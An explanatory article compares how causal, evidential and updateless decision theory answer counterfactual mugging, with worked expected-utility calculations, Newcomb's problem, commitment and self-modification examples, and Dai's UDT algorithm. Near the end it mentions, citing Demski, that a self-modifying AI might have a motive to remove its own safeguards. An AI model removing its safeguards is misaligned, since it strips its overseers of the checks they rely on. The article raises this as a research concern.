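# How causal, evidential and updateless decision theory answer counterfactual mugging

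## The problem and the ideas needed to analyse it

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how a rational agent should choose when the results are uncertain. Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tosses a coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You know that the coin landed tails, so paying will bring you nothing. The question is whether you should pay anyway.

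Decision theorists care about counterfactual mugging because it divides their theories in an unusual way. Causal and evidential decision theory, the two main theories in the academic literature, give opposite advice in Newcomb's problem, the best-known problem about a predictor, but both recommend keeping the $100 here. Updateless decision theory, a newer alternative, recommends handing it over. Each answer rests on a short calculation with correct arithmetic, but the theories disagree about which calculation should guide someone who knows how the coin fell.

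### The case as Nesov posed it

The standard version comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and got tails, and asks you for $100. Paying would change nothing else. Omega then explains that if the coin had landed heads, Omega would have worked out how you would answer this request after tails, and given you $10,000 if the answer was yes.

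From where you stand, giving up the money looks absurd. But Nesov also looks at the deal from a point before the toss, when two branches (two ways events could go) lay ahead with equal probability. Someone who would pay loses $100 in the tails branch and gains $10,000 in the heads branch, so the expected gain is

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

Someone who would refuse to pay expects $0, because they neither pay nor receive anything whichever way the coin lands. Once the coin has landed tails, the expected value no longer includes the heads branch, so paying loses $100 for certain and refusing loses nothing.

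| What you do if asked | Heads | Tails | Expected gain before the toss | Expected gain after learning of tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nesov assumes that Omega can compute what you would do even in a branch where it never asks you, but the puzzle also arises with a much weaker predictor. Suppose Omega predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability p. A payer then expects 5,000p − 50 dollars. A refuser, who collects the $10,000 only when Omega mistakes him for a payer, expects 5,000(1 − p). The payer expects more when p exceeds 0.505. Omega also doesn't have to run a copy of your mind to make its prediction. A commenter on the post points out that checking which decision theory you follow might be enough.

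### What the stipulations rule out

Most people look for loopholes when they first hear the case, and Nesov added several conditions to rule out the obvious ones.

The problem assumes that Omega is completely honest and that you know this. Otherwise, it would be sensible to conclude that a stranger with a story about a coin was trying to cheat you. One reader made this point with a parody, posting as Omega to tell everyone on the forum that the coin had come up tails and that each of them should send $100. Another reader replied that the post left out the reasons for believing it. Omega's honesty also means that the $10,000 offer was real. Omega does not announce its prediction, however. It only asks for the money, so you can pay or refuse without contradicting anything it has told you. One commenter thought that honesty required Omega to announce its prediction, and so concluded that the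 situation was impossible for anyone who would refuse.

You will also never meet Omega again. If you expected further rounds, paying now could be an ordinary investment in later ones. An example in the comments shows why this condition matters. A lottery company comes to your house while you are out, with two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money, picks the loser, and later asks you to pay him back. Several readers felt that they owed Bob the money. Others replied that you have a long relationship with Bob and would like him to do you such favours again, neither of which is true of Omega. Bob's story also doesn't link the prize to a prediction, since nothing suggests that he would have kept the winnings from a friend who would not have repaid him.

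You first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to commit yourself beforehand. Nesov notes that if you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you ever refused Omega's request. After tails you would then have to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, and everyone would agree that you should pay. As it is, you can only imagine having considered the game before the toss, when paying had an expected value of $4,950.

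The last condition, which Nesov put in a postscript, is that the coin is deterministic. It addresses readers who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some world. If the toss depended on such an event, another version of you would see heads, and paying your $100 might seem to get that person $10,000. Nesov therefore supposes that the coin lands tails in practically all worlds and that you do not care about the rest, so nobody in any world you care about will receive the $10,000.

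This condition is compatible with the coin being fair, though some readers objected that it isn't. A reply in the comments explains that the coin only needs to have had even odds given what you know, so Omega may have known all along how it would land. Omega could even ask for the $100 now because it foresees that a coin it won't toss for another thousand years will land tails. As another comment points out, Omega's foreknowledge must not have affected whether it played the game. If Omega offered the deal only when it foresaw tails, anyone who understood the deal would know from the start that heads was impossible, and the calculation that gives $4,950 would never have applied.

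The idea seems to be slightly older than its name. According to a comment on Nesov's post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a similar case in 2007 and credited it to Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar if they had met one instead. Von Korff's rule was to plan all future decisions to maximise expected utility now, then stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. Easwaran found it odd that a purely self-interested person would do this after seeing that today's stranger is a beggar. Von Korff replied that if people got their food only in this way, everyone would notice the generous doing well. That reply depends on frequent meetings, which Nesov's version does not have.

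### Credences, acts and policies

Stating the disagreement exactly requires three technical terms. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. For example, if you know that the coin is fair and have not heard the result, your credence in heads is 0.5. A utility is a number that measures how much you value an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The $4,950 above is an average of this kind.

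We can treat dollars as utilities if we assume that utility is linear in dollars, so that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes this as the usual simplifying assumption. We also assume that you care only about money, and not about pleasing Omega or satisfying your curiosity. Real people do not value money linearly, but the assumption does no harm here, because anyone who would mind losing $100 too much can imagine a larger prize.

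Updating means replacing your credences with credences conditional on what you have observed. The probability of A conditional on B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. Heads and tails cannot both occur, so when you learn that the coin landed tails, your credence in heads becomes 0 / 0.5 = 0 and your credence in tails becomes 1. Your prior is the set of credences you held before the observation, or that you imagine having held. Here you have to imagine it, because Omega told you about the game and the result together. In this prior, you know the rules and give heads and tails 0.5 each.

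Finally, we need to distinguish acts from policies. An act is something you can do in your current situation, such as handing over the $100. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation you might make. In counterfactual mugging, you have a decision to make only when you are asked for money after tails, so only two policies matter: "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". Meacham's more general notion, a "comprehensive strategy", assigns an available act to every decision problem an agent could face. He defines a decision problem by the agent's current credences, utilities and available acts.

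The $4,950 is the expected utility of a policy, calculated with the prior, while the $100 loss is the expected utility of an act, calculated with updated credences. A theory could in principle combine these features differently, evaluating policies with updated credences or acts with the prior.

### Newcomb's problem

Counterfactual mugging grew out of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), which Nesov lists as related reading, the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy, already called Omega. You may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted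 that you would take both. Omega has an excellent record of predictions, and it has already gone when you make your choice.

People who take one box point out that they nearly always leave with $1,000,000. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz calculates what you can expect from each choice if you are 95% confident that the prediction is right. If you take one box, you can expect 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000. If you take both, you can expect 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. People who take both boxes reply that your choice cannot alter what is already in the opaque box, and that whatever it holds, you get $1,000 more by taking the other box as well. Schwarz imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box, and notes that she would advise you to take both whether she saw $1,000,000 or nothing.

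The argument depends on the difference between causing a good outcome and having evidence of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next one will too, but does not cause it to. Taking one box is likewise strong evidence of a million, but does not cause it to be there. Philosophers still disagree about which relation should count. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured one box and 39% favoured two. Among the 48 decision theorists in the survey, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two.

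In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes only the opaque box expects to find a million dollars in it, whereas in counterfactual mugging, someone who pays Omega after tails knows they will get no money in return. Newcomb's problem also doesn't require a distinction between acts and policies, because the agent observes nothing beforehand that could have been different, so a policy amounts to a single act.

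### The three theories and their verdicts

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, given your current credences. It therefore recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging, where the only effect of paying is that you have $100 less.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome conditional on your performing it, again given your current credences. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is evidence that the opaque box contains the million. But in counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, you are certain that you will not get the $10,000, and nothing you do can be evidence that you will. So EDT also recommends refusing to pay.

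Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends finding the policy with the highest expected value under the prior, then doing what that policy prescribes for the observation you have made. In counterfactual mugging, the best policy is to pay, which has an expected value of $4,950. Wei Dai proposed the theory on LessWrong in August 2009, five months after Nesov's post, and counterfactual mugging is the first example in his *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

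The disagreement is narrower than these verdicts may suggest. LessWrong's wiki entry on counterfactual mugging notes that people on all sides generally accept that you should commit to paying before the toss if you can. A defender of CDT can consistently agree, because signing a contract before the toss has good expected effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position on Newcomb's problem, according to which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though actually taking one box is irrational. The theories disagree about whether you should pay if you signed no contract, have just heard that the coin landed tails, and still have the $100.

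## Why causal and evidential decision theory refuse to pay

Causal and evidential decision theory define expected utility differently, but both calculate it using the credences you have when you choose. In counterfactual mugging, you already know by then that the coin did not land heads, so the $10,000 adds nothing to the expected utility of paying.

### The step both theories share

Meacham uses one formula for both CDT and EDT. To find the expected utility of an act, you multiply the utility of each way the world might be by its probability given the act, then add the results. The two theories disagree about what "given the act" means, but both take the probabilities from the agent's current credences.

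MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make the role of observation explicit. By their definitions, a CDT agent (one who always follows CDT) chooses the act d with the highest value of

E[U | do(D = d), Obs],

while an EDT agent chooses the act with the highest value of

E[U | D = d, Obs].

E[U | ...] is the expected utility given whatever comes after the bar, D is the agent's decision, and Obs, which appears in both expressions, is everything the agent has observed. The "do" in the CDT expression means supposing causally that the agent performs the act.

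In counterfactual mugging, your observations (Obs) include the coin landing tails, so heads has probability zero before you compare paying with refusing. Supposing that you pay doesn't raise that probability in either theory. In EDT, the probability of heads given that you pay is Cr(heads and pay) / Cr(pay), where Cr is your credence. The numerator can't be larger than Cr(heads), which is zero. In CDT, supposing that you pay changes only the probabilities of things that paying would cause, and paying now doesn't cause the coin to have landed differently.

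### The causal calculation

The CDT formula is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(a)) U(o).

The sum is over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and Cr(o | do(a)) is your credence that o would result if you intervened to make act a happen. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett prefers this version of CDT, which relies on Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs.

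A causal graph has a node for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph for counterfactual mugging has nodes for your disposition to pay or refuse, Omega's prediction, the coin, your act, and the money you end up with. Your disposition influences your act and Omega's prediction. The coin also influences your act, because Omega asks for money only after tails. The coin, the prediction and your act determine the money.

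To work out what would happen if you paid, you first set the coin to tails, since you know how it landed. Then you erase every arrow leading into your act, set the act to "pay", and follow the remaining arrows forwards from it. The only thing that changes is the money. The prediction isn't an effect of your act, so its probability stays the same.

Erasing the arrows makes this an intervention. Normally, if you learned that you were going to pay, you would also learn something about your disposition, and so about what Omega had predicted. With the arrow from disposition to act erased, you learn nothing about either, because you treat the act as if something outside you had set it.

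Let q be your credence that Omega predicted you would pay. After tails, you lose $100 by paying whether or not Omega predicted it, so

EU(pay) = q × (−100) + (1 − q) × (−100) = −100

EU(refuse) = q × 0 + (1 − q) × 0 = 0.

Neither the value of q nor Omega's accuracy affects a CDT agent's answer, which would be the same for a perfect predictor as for one that guessed at random.

CDT can reach the same verdict without Pearl's graphs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other versions, including one that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981. Lewis's agent considers various hypotheses about how the things they care about depend causally on what they do. The agent finds an act's utility under each hypothesis, then averages these utilities, weighting each by their credence in the hypothesis. After tails, paying leaves you $100 poorer under every hypothesis that you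 still consider possible, so the average also favors refusing.

### The evidential calculation

The EDT formula replaces the intervention with an ordinary conditional credence:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | a) U(o).

You suppose that you perform the act, see how likely each outcome is on that supposition, and average the utilities. After tails, you are certain to lose $100 if you pay and certain to lose nothing if you refuse:

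EU(pay) = 1 × (−100) = −100

EU(refuse) = 1 × 0 = 0.

The conditional credence Cr(o | a) is undefined when Cr(a) is zero, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that this is a real problem for an agent who can predict its own choice. An EDT agent who had already worked out that it would refuse might give paying a probability of zero, which would leave the expected utility of paying undefined. Keeping the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do is a partial remedy. In counterfactual mugging, any amount of uncertainty is enough to give paying an expected utility of −100.

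EDT agrees with CDT here, even though it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz explains in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his textbook, that EDT in effect recommends the act that would be the best news. But an act can be good news only about something you don't already know. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is good news because you don't know what the opaque box contains. In counterfactual mugging, paying tells you that Omega probably predicted you would pay, but that prediction affects your money only if the coin landed heads, and you know it didn't.

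A similar argument applies to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In the original problem, according to MacDermott and colleagues, your decision is evidence of the disposition behind it, and therefore of the prediction and the money. When you can see what is in the boxes, your decision gives you no further evidence about their contents. It only affects whether you get the extra $1,000, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

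MacDermott and colleagues note that you could estimate the probabilities for EDT by watching similar agents who face the same problem and have observed the same things. Suppose that Omega has played with 1,000 people like you, and that 500 of their coins landed tails. Among those 500 people, those who paid lost $100 each and those who refused lost nothing. Many of the other 500 may have won $10,000, but you have seen tails, so they weren't in your situation.

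For CDT, you would instead run an experiment, telling people at random whether to pay in a way that Omega could not have foreseen. After tails, this would give the same results as watching people choose freely. The two methods give different results in Newcomb's problem, where people who freely chose one box would usually be far richer than those who chose both, but people randomly assigned to take both would have about $1,000 more on average than those assigned to take one.

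EDT's advice therefore depends heavily on what you know, sometimes in ways its critics find strange. In an exercise in the same chapter, Schwarz imagines that the demon in Newcomb's problem threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless you pay $100,000. EDT recommends paying. If you pay, you won't know the contents and will take one box. With 95% confidence in the prediction, you expect $950,000, or $850,000 after the payment. If you refuse, you will take both boxes whatever you see, so the demon has probably predicted this and left the opaque box empty, and you expect only about $51,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

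An EDT agent might also pay if the heads branch were real and the agent cared about it. The LessWrong post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* explains that paying could then be evidence that another version of the agent receives the $10,000. This wouldn't persuade a standard CDT agent, because paying in one branch causes nothing in the other. Nesov's postscript about the deterministic coin removes this reason for paying. But either kind of agent might still be a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction, and that possibility could give it a reason to pay.

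### When the report of the coin might be wrong

CDT and EDT give the same answer in the standard case because you are certain how the coin landed. A small change to the story makes their answers differ.

Suppose that Omega perfectly predicts whether you would hand over $100 on request, and then tosses the coin. If it lands heads and Omega has predicted that you would pay, Omega immediately puts $10,000 in your bank account. A messenger then looks at the coin and asks you for $100 if he thinks it landed tails, but he sometimes misreads it. He has now asked you, and you cannot check your account before answering. He will keep any money you give him, whatever the coin showed.

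Let e be your credence that the coin really landed heads. If the messenger is equally likely to misread heads and tails, e is his error rate. We assume that your choice is not evidence about how the coin landed.

For an EDT agent, paying is conclusive evidence that Omega predicted it. If you pay, you are certain to lose $100, but there is a probability e that you already have the $10,000. If you refuse, Omega must have predicted that too, so your account holds nothing extra:

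EU(pay) = 10,000e − 100

EU(refuse) = 0.

So EDT recommends paying whenever e is greater than 0.01, for example when the messenger misreads one coin in fifty.

For a CDT agent, the $10,000 is either in the account or not, and paying the messenger doesn't affect which. If q is again your credence that Omega predicted you would pay, then

EU(pay) = 10,000eq − 100

EU(refuse) = 10,000eq.

Refusing is better by $100 whatever the values of e and q.

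| Credence that the coin really landed heads | Advantage of paying according to EDT | Advantage of paying according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$100 | −$100 |
| 0.5% | −$50 | −$100 |
| 1% | $0 | −$100 |
| 2% | $100 | −$100 |
| 50% | $4,900 | −$100 |
| 100% | $9,900 | −$100 |

When e is 0%, this is the choice you face in counterfactual mugging after tails. When e is 100%, it is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. You can keep $100 that is certainly yours or give it up, and giving it up is evidence that you already have $10,000. A CDT agent refuses to pay the messenger for the same reason they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent refuses only when they are at least 99% sure that the coin landed tails.

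The threshold is only slightly higher if Omega sometimes makes mistakes. If it predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability p, EDT recommends paying when e × (2p − 1) is greater than 0.01. At 95% accuracy, e must be above about 1.1%. But not every doubt about Omega's story would lead an EDT agent to pay. If you suspect that Omega is lying and has no $10,000 to give, for example, paying isn't evidence that you have received anything.

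### Committing before the toss

In a variant of the original game, Omega explains the rules before tossing the coin and gives you a chance to commit to paying after tails.

A commitment has to be more than an intention. Meacham says the ability to bind oneself could mean having an extra act available now that fixes what will happen later, or having the willpower to carry out a plan. Willpower doesn't help here, because someone who planned to pay and then did so after tails would no longer be following CDT or EDT. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, argues that we usually follow through on an intention because we have learned nothing relevant since forming it, or because our earlier decision already determines what we do. If you merely intended to pay Omega, neither reason applies after tails, because you have learned how the coin landed and are still free to refuse.

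Suppose first that you can make a binding commitment, and that Omega makes its prediction afterwards. A CDT agent reasons that committing will cause Omega to predict payment, so committing has an expected utility of $4,950, the figure Nesov calculated for a payer. Without a commitment, the agent will refuse after tails, Omega will predict this, and the expected utility is 0. An EDT agent gets the same figures. Both agents therefore commit, and both would pay any amount below $4,950 for the chance to do so.

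LessWrong's wiki entry *updateless decision theory* calls both theories "dynamically inconsistent" in this case, because an agent following either one would want before the toss to pay if the coin landed tails, but would refuse once it did. This can happen even if the agent's preferences stay the same, because the agent has learned how the coin landed.

The order of events matters more to CDT than to EDT. Suppose that Omega examined you last week and wrote down its prediction, but won't toss the coin until tomorrow. Today you hear about the game and have your first chance to commit. A CDT agent cannot now affect what Omega wrote. Using q for the credence that Omega predicted payment, the agent calculates

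EU(commit) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × q × 10,000 = 5,000q − 50

EU(do not commit) = 5,000q.

For a CDT agent, committing adds an even chance of having to pay $100, which lowers its expected utility by $50, so it doesn't commit even if Omega is a perfect predictor. For an EDT agent, committing is evidence about what Omega wrote last week. With a perfect predictor, the EDT agent expects $4,950 if it commits and $0 if it doesn't, just as when the prediction came later.

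| When you can first commit | Gain from committing according to CDT | Gain from committing according to EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction and the toss | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| After the prediction, before the toss | −$50 | $4,950 |
| After learning that the coin landed tails | −$100 | −$100 |

Meacham gives a similar example using Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made its prediction before you were born, nothing you do can influence it, so even a CDT agent who can commit will take both boxes and probably get only $1,000. An EDT agent does well even when the boxes are transparent, provided they can commit to taking one box before they see inside.

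But EDT agents can have reason to commit only while they don't know the outcome. Meacham also considers an agent who is certain from the start of what is in both boxes. Such an agent never regards taking one box as good news, so EDT never recommends committing to it. Similarly, an EDT agent who had always known that Omega's coin would land tails would never have reason to commit to paying.

### How each agent would rewrite its own decision rule

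A commitment to pay Omega covers a single game that you know about. An agent that can change its own decision rule can also adopt one that covers games it hasn't heard of yet. In Nesov's version, you had no chance to commit to paying Omega in particular, but you might once have been able to adopt a general rule that covers the case.

Meacham calls a decision rule "self-recommending" from a given point of view if the behaviour of someone who follows it is among the best by the rule's own standard. He sets aside agents who expect to handle new evidence badly, change what they value, or depart from the rule. Any of these could give an agent a reason to distrust its later choices even if the rule were a good one. The agent in counterfactual mugging expects none of them. Yet before the toss and Omega's prediction, CDT and EDT both rank the behaviour of a committed payer above that of someone who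 will follow CDT or EDT after tails, so neither theory is self-recommending from that point of view.

To show what a CDT agent would do about this, Soares and Fallenstein consider an artificial agent that is about to be copied and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Before the copying, the agent can rewrite its rule so that it will cooperate. The copy will inherit the new rule, so the rewrite causes both players to cooperate, and the agent gets 2 instead of 1. If the agent waits until after the copying, CDT recommends leaving the rule alone, because changing it would no longer affect the copy and cooperating would lower the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the copy did.

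Soares and Fallenstein conclude from this that, at any time t, CDT recommends adopting a rule that always chooses whatever would have been best according to causal reasoning at t. An agent with such a rule does well in problems that begin after t but still does badly in problems that began before it.

In counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent that doesn't yet know how the coin landed would therefore adopt a rule of paying any Omega that makes its prediction after the rewriting. Under the new rule, the agent would still refuse to pay if Omega made its prediction earlier, even if Omega predicted the rewriting, because adopting the rule now cannot affect a prediction that Omega has already made.

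An EDT agent has a reason to adopt a broader rule. "Son of CDT" and "Son of EDT" are common names for what the two kinds of agent would turn themselves into. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers an Omega that made its prediction before the agent changed its rule. Son of CDT refuses to pay, but Son of EDT may pay, because the decision to change the rule was evidence of what Omega had predicted. The post also notes that, under either theory, if Omega asks for the money before you have changed your rule, you still have no reason to pay, since you already know that the coin landed tails.

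Soares and Fallenstein use a case of blackmail to show how costly the gap in the CDT agent's new rule could be. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he obtains the code but before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse.

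An agent that would rewrite itself in this way does better, because the researcher can predict the rewrite from the original code and leaves the agent alone. But a CDT agent reasons that its choice now cannot affect what the researcher concludes from code he already has, and that if he releases the virus, paying $100 million will be cheaper than losing $150 million. So it keeps its old rule, and the researcher, who can predict this, blackmails it. If the agent is certain the researcher expects it to keep its old rule, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change, since it thinks refusing the blackmail would cost it an extra $50 million.

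According to Soares and Fallenstein, EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons. They study the subject because an advanced AI system might be able to change its own decision procedure. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski examines more broadly which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, because a system that starts out with safeguards might have a motive to remove them. Philosophers disagree about whether needing such commitments makes a theory worse.

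### When the game repeats

A CDT agent may also pay without any commitment if Omega will return. LessWrong's older wiki entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* suggests that CDT recommends paying in a repeated game, because paying raises the chance of winning $10,000 in the next round. This is correct if paying today influences Omega's later predictions.

Suppose that Omega bases each prediction on what you did the last time it asked. The coin has landed tails today, and there is a probability r that Omega will return for exactly one more round. If you pay now, Omega will predict that you would pay next time, and you will get $10,000 if the next coin lands heads. Paying therefore costs $100 and brings an expected benefit of

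r × 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000r.

A CDT agent pays if r is greater than 2%. In the last round, though, it refuses after tails because it has no later predictions to influence.

A better predictor would foresee that refusal. If Omega knew that a CDT agent would refuse in the last round whatever it had done before, the agent would gain nothing by paying in the round before, so it would refuse then too. If everyone knows how many rounds there will be, the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, and the agent never pays. If nobody knows which round will be the last, the argument has no starting point, and paying to maintain a good record can still be worthwhile.

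An EDT agent can have a reason to pay even if paying can't influence the later predictions. Suppose Omega sealed all its predictions in envelopes before the first round. A CDT agent would refuse every time the coin landed tails, because nothing it did could change them. But an EDT agent who doesn't know when the game will end may regard paying today as evidence that it would also pay in later rounds, and so that Omega predicted it would. A later round is worth $4,950 on average to an agent who would pay in it, assuming Omega predicts correctly. So EDT recommends paying today if doing so raises the agent's credence that it would pay in just one later round by a little over two percentage points.

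## How updateless decision theory decides to pay

By the summer of 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked out a decision theory whose agents take one box in Newcomb's problem without needing any commitment. These agents still could not justify paying Omega in counterfactual mugging, because they updated on the coin, as CDT and EDT agents do. Wei Dai published UDT that August, and its agents pay because they do not update.

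### The gap in timeless decision theory

Timeless decision theory (TDT) treats your choice as the result of a computation that may also take place elsewhere. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) extends CDT's causal graphs to represent correlated computations. In Newcomb's problem, you and Omega both compute your choice. A TDT agent supposes that the two computations give the same answer, so it takes one box. For similar reasons, it cooperates with an agent like itself in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma.

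In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), Yudkowsky included counterfactual mugging among the problems for which he had no general theory. He thought the right answer was obviously to pay, because an agent that expected to meet many such problems would rewrite itself into one that pays. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, and then to carry out that decision even though he did know. He could describe this informally but had no algorithm for it.

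The LessWrong user riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, writes out the formula for each theory, which makes the difficulty easy to see. In the notation used above for CDT and EDT, a TDT agent chooses the act a with the highest value of

E[U | TDT outputs a, Obs].

The agent supposes that its whole decision procedure gives a particular output, which affects Omega's prediction as well as the agent's own act. But the agent still conditions on its observations (Obs), so after tails it refuses to pay, for the same reason a CDT or EDT agent does.

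### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with source code S. The algorithm receives an input X, which encodes all of the agent's memories and perceptions, and returns an output Y. In counterfactual mugging, X includes Omega's announcement that the coin landed tails, and Y is either "pay" or "refuse".

Dai then asks what would follow if S returned one output rather than another. Any program that runs S on input X would receive that output. The choice also has consequences for programs that don't contain S. Suppose a program uses different code, S′, that always gives the same output as S. If S returns "pay", S′ does too. Dai calls this a logical consequence of the choice. No signal has to pass between S and S′, and they can run at different times.

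Omega's method of prediction may work like S′, reaching the same answer as you by a different route.

Dai treats the world as a program that calls S wherever the agent makes a decision. The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it considers a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. In the simplest case, it gives each candidate a fixed probability. An execution history Eᵢ is a record of everything that happens when Pᵢ runs, and the agent's utility function assigns a value to each combination of histories.

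To compare outputs, the agent needs to know how the programs would run if S returned each output. It can't always prove this, because its time and computing power are limited. Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates the probability of each combination of histories for each possible output. He doesn't explain how this subroutine would work, and he calls the underlying question, how to handle uncertainty about mathematics, an open problem.

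The rest is a calculation of expected utility. For each output Y, the algorithm computes

Σ P_Y(E) U(E),

where E is a combination of histories, U(E) is its utility, and P_Y(E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if S returns Y. The algorithm then returns the output with the highest total.

Dai's algorithm uses X to find the places where its output matters. Unlike an updating agent, it doesn't rule out the worlds that conflict with its observations and scale up the probabilities of the rest. If a program never calls S with input X and doesn't depend on the output in any other way, it adds the same amount to the total for every Y, so the algorithm can ignore it. In counterfactual mugging, the algorithm has to count the heads world, because what Omega does there depends on what S returns after tails.

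### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai represents the game as a short program, which amounts to this:

```
world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is tails and S(tails) is "pay":
        subtract 100 from balance
    if coin is heads and Predict(S, tails) is "pay":
        add 10,000 to balance
```

S(tails) is the agent's answer when it sees tails and Omega asks for the money. Predict(S, tails) is Omega's prediction of that answer. The agent values the balance after heads and the balance after tails equally, so each has a weight of 0.5.

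Suppose the prediction is always right. If S returns "pay" after tails, the balance is $0 in the tails world and $10,100 in the heads world, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", the balance is $100 in both worlds. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, which is the figure Nesov calculated from a point before the toss.

The agent does this calculation after it has seen tails, but it gives the heads world a weight of 0.5. The weights determine how much each world counts when the agent compares outputs, and its observations don't change them. It can still report correctly that the coin landed tails.

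### Why UDT now chooses whole policies

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, looks for the best output only for the input it has received. In 2010 he found that this can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself, and proposed a revised version, UDT 1.1. In riceissa's comparison, the problem that exposed this fault is the one on which the two versions differ.

Omega copies you and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose different letters, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

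Suppose you are number 1 and follow UDT 1.0. You need to work out what choosing A would imply about number 2, who runs the same algorithm on a different input. If it implies that number 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry your choosing B implies that number 2 chooses B, and you get nothing either way. If it implies that number 2 chooses B, then your choosing B implies that number 2 chooses A, and you get $10 either way. A and B look equally good on both assumptions, so if you break ties alphabetically, you choose A. Number 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so you both get nothing.

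UDT 1.1 first sets its input aside and compares all the possible mappings from inputs to outputs, of which this problem has four. Two of them give both copies the same letter and earn nothing. The other two, "A if 1, B if 2" and "B if 1, A if 2", each earn $10 for each copy. Both copies break this tie in the same way, say in favour of "A if 1, B if 2". Each then looks up its own number in that mapping, so they choose different letters.

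LessWrong's wiki entry on *updateless decision theory* gives an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows the result to a single agent, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent treats the two choices as independent and assigns probability r to taking $10 after the other result. The expected value is then 10r dollars for taking $10 and 20(1 − r) dollars for taking $20, so the agent takes $10 if r is greater than two thirds. Its belief about the other choice may be correct, since the same reasoning would lead it to take $10 after the other result too. UDT 1.1 compares the policies directly and takes $20 whichever way the coin lands.

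McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised theory formally. Let f be a mapping that assigns an output to every input, which is what we have been calling a policy. The expected utility of f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

The sum is over every combination of histories E. M(f, E) is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that the worlds would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The algorithm finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility, then returns f*(X), the output that f* assigns to the input it has received. As McAllister notes, finding f* doesn't depend on any input, so an agent that remembers f* never has to find it again.

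A comment under Dai's original post suggests a more intuitive way to think of this. Imagine that the creator of S had enough time and computing power to write a table listing the best output for every input S might receive. S should return the table's output for X. In counterfactual mugging, the creator would write "pay" next to "tails", because paying had a positive expected value when they wrote the table.

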